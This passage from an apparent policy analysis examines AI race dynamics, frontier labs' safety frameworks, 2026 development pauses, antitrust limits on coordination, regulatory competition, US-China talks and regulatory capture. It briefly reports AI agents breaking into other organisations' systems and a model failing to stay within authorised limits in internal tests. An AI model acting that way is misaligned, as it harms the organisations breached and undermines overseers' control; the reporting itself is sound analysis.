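| All competitors with such models can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed to do so |
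| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's list omits the situation in the last row, where the race models predict the most danger. The promise to delay while ahead closely resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. The promise to match safe competitors describes how a company would behave in a trust dilemma, but it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each, it would have only a 41% chance of getting it about all four.

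"Highly capable" also sets a high bar. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under a July revision, Anthropic would not count a model that only kept progress at its usual rate, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without it. The same version adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the list doesn't cover, but doesn't commit it to doing so.

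In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were critical at first but came to see the change more favourably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They preferred that the company retreat openly rather than keep the promise and use its exception to get out of it.

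They also argued that a real pause would have been a believable warning to governments, whereas a report in which a company acknowledges high risk but justifies release anyway will alarm fewer people. And if Anthropic thinks the problem is collective action, they argued, then by its own reasoning it should campaign harder for regulation than it has. Anthropic's gift to a group associated with Public First partly answers this criticism, but the company can still choose which rules to campaign for.

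### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI had written a similar condition into its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) warned that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

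OpenAI's conditions are stricter than simply letting it copy the least careful rival, but its check on overall risk could still allow small increases to add up. Suppose a reckless developer's model creates a 10% chance of disaster, and five other developers would each add one percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each could call its own addition small, yet together they would raise the risk from 10% to 15%. Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out this kind of reasoning. Its 2026 policy allows it, but requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

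New laws may not make these promises much firmer. OpenAI explains in a separate document how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU, and says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those duties. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in separate documents. A regulator may therefore find it easier to enforce legal requirements than a company's voluntary commitments.

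### What the companies stopped in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press covered OpenAI's wider pause in September, and Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a release.

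| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, as it announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
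| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, until it was confident of additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October | Shelved, with no new date reported |

The companies made sacrifices to take these measures. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its most valuable products and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A strict prisoner's dilemma, in which a company always does better by continuing, cannot explain these decisions.

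Neither company made its pause depend on the other's. Both were dealing with failures of their own, so the overlap in August doesn't show that one was following the other. OpenAI's restraint did not stop Google from announcing a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within a week of the news of OpenAI's wider pause. Google restricted access to the model at first, and may have planned the launch long before.

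### Attempts to hold back together

In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for shared restraint in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter didn't bind their employers, so it gave no company a reason to expect its rivals to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally.

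Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Neither company promised to slow down if the other did. The evaluators could make such a promise possible later, but only if they report their findings to someone outside the company they monitor. A company that withdrew its commitment would lose some of its reputation but face no agreed penalty.

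ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. On his view, each company can judge for itself when to wait. This works if the company that takes a risk also bears most of the harm, but not if much of the harm falls on others.

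On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Because the companies signed together, none had to go first. But the accord is voluntary and states no penalties, though Trump described it as "morally binding". Its auditors would check a company's controls, not whether it has kept to an agreed pace.

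### The antitrust obstacle

Coordination on pace is the part of Amodei's proposal that would do most to end a race, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to release products later, a court may see this as an agreement to restrict supply. A company can face criminal fines of up to $100 million, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

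Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and left that question to Congress. There is good reason to be suspicious of agreements to slow down, because they can delay safety improvements as well as dangerous products. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled without a trial.

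Antitrust law leaves companies some room to coordinate. They may lobby together for a statute that slows all of them, because American courts protect joint petitions to government. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Such a letter would not stop private lawsuits, and only Congress could give a broad exemption. Companies have had less general guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

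A company can also publish a policy on how it will respond to its rivals without making an agreement with them. The clauses about rivals in the safety frameworks do this, which may be one reason companies have preferred them to a contract. But a court could treat a series of matching public promises as evidence of an agreement. Such promises also do little to change what rivals expect if the rivals cannot rely on them.

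### Which game the record fits

Self-interest best explains the pauses of 2026. Each company stopped work after its own systems had failed, when continuing could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and more break-ins. For a short time, each company may have been better off stopping regardless of what its rivals did. Executives may also have cared about the public, but self-interest is enough to explain the pauses.

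Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment is harder to classify. A company that expects its rivals to race will withdraw an unconditional promise in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. The two differ only when a company has good evidence that its rivals are holding back. In a trust dilemma it would then hold back too, which is what Anthropic now says it would do. No developer has yet faced that choice with reliable evidence. Altman's quick agreement to match Anthropic on evaluators is only slightly encouraging, because admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than stopping a training run.

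Anthropic and OpenAI at least describe their situation as a trust dilemma, and their public support for a slower pace would be odd if they wanted to race regardless. Zuckerberg's position is a problem for both. If Meta sees little danger in an unrestrained race, better information about its rivals' restraint will not persuade it to slow down, and the others would have to decide whether they could hold back if Meta did not.

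## Why states hold back from regulating

A national law could make Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic slow down together, which their own promises have not done. But a government weighing such a law also has to consider what other countries will do. Some governments fear that investment will leave, and others that a rival will become stronger.

### Competition for investment

AI developers can choose where to build data centres, hire researchers and release products. Each government therefore worries that strict rules will drive investment elsewhere, and sets weaker rules than it would if other governments matched it. Economists call this regulatory competition, or a race to the bottom when it lowers standards everywhere.

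Suppose two similar countries are considering the same safety rule. In each, the rule would prevent $3 billion of harm a year and cost $1 billion, for a net gain of $2 billion. If only one country adopts it, investment worth $m billion a year moves to the other.

| | The other country adopts the rule | The other country does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt the rule** | 2 | 2 − m |
| **Do not adopt it** | m | 0 |

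A country does better by adopting the rule if m is less than 2 and worse if m is more than 2, whatever the other country does. If m is 3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, so neither adopts the rule and each misses out on the $2 billion it would have gained if both had. If m is 1, both adopt it without any agreement.

The outcome depends on how much investment would move, which governments don't know. Companies know more, but they have a reason to exaggerate the amount. A government that sees a 60% chance of losing $4 billion in investment and a 40% chance of losing nothing will expect to lose $2.4 billion and decide against the rule, even if no investment would have left.

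Rules against large disasters are even harder to adopt, because much of their benefit goes to foreigners. If only half of the $3 billion in prevented harm would have fallen at home, the country's net gain is $0.5 billion, and a small loss of investment is enough to deter it from regulating.

The mechanism also works only if companies can escape the rule by moving. A developer can avoid one country's ban on training large models by training them in another, but it can't avoid a rule on models sold in that country without giving up its customers there. The EU's AI Act is mostly the second kind of rule, since it covers anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based. A company can still threaten to withhold its products, but carrying out the threat would cost it revenue.

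### Fear of a stronger rival

A government competing for investment would welcome the same rule everywhere, but one in a security rivalry wants above all to restrain its opponent and will accept economic losses to stay ahead.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These restrictions cost American companies sales, so a government that cared only about investment would have little reason to impose them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a security reason for staying ahead, saying that American developers needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

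The two fears also need different remedies. Governments that compete for investment could agree on a common minimum standard and check each other's laws. Security rivals need to know what is happening inside each other's data centres, and the difficulty of verifying this makes a race between states so hard to stop.

Politicians often appeal at once to the fear of losing data centres to other countries and the fear of falling behind China, but a policy that responds to one fear may weaken arguments based on the other. President Trump said on 20 November that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If his government could enforce this, strict American rules could no longer drive American data centres overseas. Opponents of regulation would lose that argument and have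 to rely more on the rivalry with China.

### Who has the power to regulate

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, wrote *The Tragedy of AI Governance* for Just Security while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. He argued that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. By then, companies had most of the computing power and many of the researchers. Universities had released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford tracked. Governments could still legislate, but Chesterman thought most of them feared regulating too much more than regulating too little. He considered this fear rational for small countries, which have to take rules from larger ones anyway.

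His claim fits small countries better than large ones. The EU has leverage because companies want access to its customers, and it has used that leverage, though China has used even more. Chesterman noted that China alone had broken up large technology companies, in a campaign from 2020 to 2023 that cut their market value by trillions of dollars. The United States has the most leverage over frontier developers because most of them are based there. Whether the claim holds therefore depends largely on how interested American politicians are in regulation, which an election can change.

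In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat regulation as a game with several moves. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies next comply or evade, the government enforces the rule or tolerates the evasion, and companies can then choose to leave the market. The result may be no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or fewer companies in the market.

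For example, suppose compliance would cost a company €100 million a year and evasion carries a one-in-four chance of a €300 million fine. Evasion then costs €75 million on average, so the company evades. If the regulator hires enough inspectors to double the chance of a fine, evasion costs €150 million on average and the company complies. It leaves the market only if it earns less than €100 million there before compliance costs. A government can therefore weaken a strict law by hiring too few people to enforce it, which is one reason to worry about the EU's small evaluation unit.

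When several countries regulate, companies can also play them off against each other. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results:

- Countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion.
- Governments agree on common rules.
- Companies follow one large market's rules everywhere.
- Countries insist on their own rules at any cost, and companies build separate products or leave.

They expect governments to insist on their own rules where security or industrial policy is at stake, and to cooperate where a common rule saves money. They also warn that governments might agree on common rules that are weak because companies wrote them.

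This account has no estimates of what evasion or withdrawal costs, so it can fit many outcomes after the fact. But its main prediction has held up so far, since the EU, China and the American states have all kept their own rules. This is some evidence against a simple race to the bottom, which would have left them all with similarly weak rules.

### Barriers to an international agreement

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, examines why governments have not agreed on binding international rules and gives a separate reason for each group of actors.

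| Actor | Main barrier |
|---|---|
| United States | Hosts many of the largest AI companies, prefers to shield them, and can regulate at home if it changes its mind |
| China | Cannot accept inspections that show outsiders its models' confidential weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or its training methods |
| Middle powers, such as the UK | Rely on AI for growth and fear losing access to the best systems |
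| Developing countries | Depend on American or Chinese technology and put access before rules |
| International bodies | Cannot enforce rules, lack technical staff, and often need a consensus that weakens the text |

Britain's case resembles regulatory competition. The government elected in 2024 promised AI regulation, but Wilkinson and colleagues report that it has concentrated on attracting American investment. Most developing countries have no frontier developers to lose, so they worry instead that suppliers will not serve them if they regulate.

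The paper's explanation of American policy is less convincing. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through an international agreement, because it can regulate at home. But American law can't stop a Chinese developer from taking risks that endanger Americans, so Congress would have a reason to seek an agreement if it ever wanted strict limits on frontier models.

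Wilkinson and colleagues add that governments disagree about the facts. Developers run most of the tests on their own models and have commercial reasons to keep the results private. This makes it harder to settle the disagreements about risk that can keep a race going. The paper concludes that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis.

### How the EU came to delay its high-risk rules

European governments were worried about competitiveness before the AI Act became law. Wilkinson and colleagues note that in 2023 France and Germany lobbied successfully to weaken the Act's requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Both countries had young developers of their own, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

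The campaign for a delay came largely from European business. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. They complained that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for Europe to compete. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, replied that there would be no pause.

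In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on European competitiveness, called for a pause in the rules on high-risk uses until Europe understood their drawbacks better. In November France and Germany backed a one-year delay. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws.

The Commission's main reason was that European standards bodies had missed their deadline for the technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. It therefore proposed that the high-risk duties should start only once standards or similar guidance were ready, with final dates in case they never were. Parliament and the member states dropped this condition and kept the final dates. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending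 law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

| High-risk duties | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The late standards explain only part of the decision. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, and in June 2025, before the open letter, the commissioner responsible for technology had already said she would not rule out a delay if they were not ready. But the Commission could have limited itself to guidance and a short delay, and it already knew about the problem when its spokesman ruled out a pause in July. It changed its position after four months of lobbying by companies and large member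 states.

American pressure may also have contributed to the EU's retreat. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Wilkinson and colleagues list fear of an American backlash among the retreat's causes, along with industry pressure and worries about growth. Such threats can make a government weaken its rules even if no company intends to move.

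The threat of relocation explains less of the EU's delay. A bank can't escape a European rule on credit scoring by moving its head office to Texas, so the more plausible fear was that European companies would adopt AI too slowly. The Omnibus also left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged, although the open letter had asked for a pause there too. Frontier developers are among the most mobile companies the Act covers, so if the EU had acted because it feared they would leave, it would probably have delayed their duties first.

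### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The main result came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

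The governments then went two years without official AI talks. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, considered it overdue given the number of incidents with frontier systems. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two presidents set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

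*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese text, which calls them an "AI Dialogue" but is otherwise nearly identical. In both texts, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to meet again in or by November, but they do not promise to limit AI development.

Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November. He expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared testing methods would help a later agreement, because each side would need a way to judge whether the other's models were safe.

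Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, and that officials had not yet settled the details of the incident channel. Trump told other leaders there, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ found no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

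These two statements may be compatible, since a government that fears China more than it fears losing investment could reject a world regulator and still want a deal that binds China. But Trump also opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, so joint guardrails that slowed American developers would contradict what he had just said.

Bessent described the most specific result, an understanding that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This goes beyond the nuclear agreement of 2024, but it probably requires little of either government, since generals have their own reasons to stay in command. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance, and they still had to decide what counted as a major operation.

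By early December, the two governments had resumed talks and reached a modest agreement, but neither had accepted a limit on the models its companies build. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The talks are still an improvement on the standstill that Wilkinson and colleagues described in March. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other, even while both continue to race.

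### When strict rules spread or survive

Regulatory competition can also push standards up. Anu Bradford, an American law professor, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for cases in which companies follow EU rules everywhere. This happens when the EU market is too large to give up, the EU can enforce a strict rule, the rule applies based on where consumers are, since they can't easily move, and making one product is cheaper than making two. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched its chargers to USB-C worldwide after the EU required it.

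Some EU rules on AI affect products sold elsewhere more than others do. Training a frontier model is expensive, so developers have reason to sell the same one in many countries. If a developer tests that model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the EU, it has also tested the model it sells in Brazil. But it can switch off a feature, add a label or publish a document in Europe alone. The Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, should therefore be stronger for duties on how companies train and test models than for duties on how they present them to users.

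Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the effect has not yet appeared in AI, and Lancieri and colleagues think it unlikely in the short to medium term. Much of the Chatham House evidence concerns other governments, many of which have turned away from the EU's approach, but companies can behave differently. Most large AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and some of the testing it calls for will benefit users elsewhere, even if their governments don't copy the AI Act.

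American states provide stronger evidence against a race to the bottom. California had the most to lose, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there, yet it was the first state to pass a law on frontier models. New York and Illinois followed. Part of the explanation is that a developer that leaves New York is still subject to its law if it offers its models there. But Colorado postponed its 2024 law on high-risk AI from February to June 2026 after companies objected.

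China regulated generative AI in 2023, while it was trying to catch up with the United States. It could do this partly because the government blocks many foreign services, so Chinese developers can't easily move abroad and still serve Chinese users. The government also wanted to control what chatbots say about politics, and accepted some economic cost to do so. Even so, it softened the rules before they took effect. The draft required training data to be true and accurate, while the final version asked developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public.

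### Whether companies carried out their threats

Trade groups often predict that strict rules will drive business away. For example, *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, from the app developers' trade group ACT, warns that if the United States copies European regulation, "capital and talent will migrate". ACT gives no estimate of how much would move.

Frontier developers have mostly stayed where they are. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and the company has since opened several European offices. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a strict California bill on frontier models, could make engineers and entrepreneurs leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but signed a milder law in 2025, and OpenAI stayed in San Francisco.

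Some companies do move, but their owners' reasons may have little to do with AI rules. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, and he blamed a state law on schools and gender identity. The next month he supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

Companies have withheld products more often than they have relocated. Google closed its search engine in mainland China in 2010 after a dispute partly over censorship. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. But some of the delays were temporary, and the AI Act was not always the reason. Apple blamed an EU competition law for its delay and brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after their American release. Meta's assistant reached the EU about 18 months late,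 after a dispute over data protection. Europeans lost some months of access, a real harm but a much smaller one than losing an industry.

In a 1995 review, Adam Jaffe and three colleagues likewise found little evidence that environmental regulation had driven American manufacturers abroad, partly because compliance was a small share of most companies' costs. AI developers may be more mobile than manufacturers, but they also need scarce researchers, reliable electricity and customers. The transparency duties now in force cost little compared with losing any of these.

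The record is reassuring only about mild laws. If a company's threat to leave persuades legislators to drop a strict bill, nobody learns whether it would have left. California's SB 1047 would have let the state sue AI developers over serious harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it for other stated reasons, and nobody knows whether it would have driven any developers out of the state.

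## How companies shape the rules written for them

A company that stays in a country can still try to change the laws there. It can lobby legislators, advise regulators, pay for research and hire former officials. Governments often need this contact because companies know the most about their own products, but it can also produce rules that serve the companies at the public's expense.

### What counts as capture

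The classic account is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). His thesis, quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), is that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can keep out new competitors, keep prices up and hinder substitute products, which no firm can lawfully do by itself. Politicians grant these favours in return for votes and money. Customers may lose more than the industry gains, but each loses too little to fight back, as in Olson's theory. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

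For AI, Stigler's theory predicts that large developers will ask for rules that only they can afford to follow, such as an expensive licence. Many critics of the industry fear the reverse, that developers will obtain weak rules or none. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), use a definition of regulatory capture that covers both. The policy outcome must be against the public interest and must result from industry influence on policymakers. Successful lobbying for a good law is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad law that industry had no part in.

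People disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve, they named 14 goals. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews mentioned preventing harm, but no other goal came up in more than seven. If an audit requirement is removed from a law, someone who mainly wants innovation may see an improvement where someone who mainly wants safety sees capture. People can therefore use the definition to settle a case only if they already agree on what the law is for.

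### Five channels of influence

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies often warn officials that regulation would help China win an AI race. Companies also publish their own safety policies, which can become the starting point for a law. California and New York now require large developers to publish safety frameworks similar to ones Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written. Legislators may have copied a practice that works, but if they start from what companies already do, they are less likely to consider a duty no company has adopted, such as getting a licence before training a model.

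Governments also rely on companies for expertise. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* relays a New York Times report that the White House was discussing a working group of technology executives and officials to examine how the government might oversee AI. Companies can choose what to share in these settings. Wei and colleagues cite OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer told them that debating technical details with a company was like arguing with the military about its own statistics. Access is also uneven. Another interviewee said that 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on AI in 2023 were with industry.

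Companies also shape rules by funding research, though this works more slowly. Universities can seldom afford the computing power that large models need, so many academics depend on companies for money or equipment. A company can benefit without changing anyone's conclusions by supporting researchers who already agree with it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, point out that large technology companies sponsor FAccT, a leading conference on the harms of algorithms. The researchers published their own fierce criticism of the industry there, so sponsorship clearly doesn't silence everyone. Its effect on which questions researchers choose is much harder to observe.

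Staff also move between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI developer Mistral, then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some duties. In the United States, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer took a policy job at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. An official who hopes for such a job may treat a future employer leniently, although governments also need people who have worked with the technology. The experts disagreed about how much this mattered in early 2024. Some expected this movement to grow once there were AI rules to interpret, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them.

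Finally, officials may come to share the industry's outlook without being offered anything in return. Experts in seven interviews mentioned the influence of status, and one described politicians who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives dismissed outside critics as out of date and claimed that people who build AI understand its risks best. None of the experts thought that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as some scholars believe American regulators did with banks. This kind of influence is the hardest to prove, because an official who agrees with a company may have been persuaded by the merits of its argument.

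### How strong the evidence is

Wei and colleagues held their interviews in January and February 2024. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel for company influence in 15 of them, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Those who worried about the future mostly expected weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against their competitors.

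These numbers reflect the worries of a small group of well-placed experts, not which channel changed the most laws. Wei and colleagues excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models and showed each expert a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of the answers. No law on general-purpose AI was being enforced in the United States, Britain or the EU at the time, so the experts had little to say about enforcement.

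Birhane and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, and breaches or strained readings of existing law. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is needless red tape (15 articles).

The study shows how varied the industry's methods are, but Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Their results depend heavily on which articles they read. They drew 25 from a collection they had made while discussing regulatory capture, and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Two people labelled each article. Before discussing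 their differences, they agreed completely on 21 articles and agreed on no mechanism in 35.

Their idea of capture is also much broader than the two-part definition. They count a company ignoring copyright law as capture, although breaking a law is different from influencing how legislators write it.

Written comments to American agencies show more directly what companies tell regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It tested the idea of "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision by supplying more technical material than anyone else can handle. If companies were doing this through public comments, their comments should cite the most evidence.

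Companies' comments cited fewer sources than those of every other kind of organisation. For the same length of text, comments from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as companies' comments. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as the companies themselves, so firms may be leaving the legal arguments to them.

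Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own work. They found no reliable difference between companies and other groups, but 38 organisations of several kinds accounted for 55% of all such citations. Of the research that universities cited, 40% was their own, compared with 16% for businesses, although the paper's discussion suggests that businesses cite their own research most often.

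These results weaken the case that companies capture regulators through public comments, but they don't rule out capture through other channels. Tran and colleagues could not tell whether any citation affected a regulator, partly because many of the proposals never led to a rule. A company may also need few citations if officials accept its word about its own systems. Tran and colleagues also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

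### From draft to law

Successive drafts of a law are better evidence of influence, especially when companies have said publicly what they wanted. The table shows some of the main changes to four texts on frontier AI.

| Text | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | A new state agency for frontier models | No new agency |
| California SB 1047 | Civil penalties for poor precautions even if no harm followed | Penalties only after harm or under an imminent threat |
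| California SB 1047 | False safety statements punishable as perjury | Civil penalties only |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Independent audits every year from 2030 | No audits |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| New York RAISE Act | Fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
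| EU code of practice (2025) | Large-scale discrimination among the risks that providers must assess | Rights left to providers' own assessment; four other risks compulsory |

In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators it would support SB 1047 if they made changes, including dropping the proposed new agency and limiting penalties imposed before any harm occurred. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, accepted many of these requests in August. He also removed the perjury clause, which start-up investors had attacked, claiming it could send founders to prison.

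The concessions won over few opponents. Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it despite its narrow scope, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts this resistance with the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed that August to let a federal institute test their models.

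After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on a new approach. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, had co-founded an AI start-up and publicly opposed the bill. Yet the group's report favoured independent assessment of developers as well as transparency, so her involvement doesn't explain why SB 53 became law without audits. Wiener dropped the audit requirement in September 2025, shortly before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. All the large developers would save money without audits, so the timing alone doesn't show who got the requirement removed.

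In August 2025 OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules, including SB 53, if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a much narrower version of this idea, which lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and technology trade groups and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. She then proposed replacing most of the text with language from California's new law. The compromise she signed in December cut the maximum fines by 90%, but it kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and set up an office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it. Similar wording helps companies that have to follow both laws, even where their duties are no lighter.

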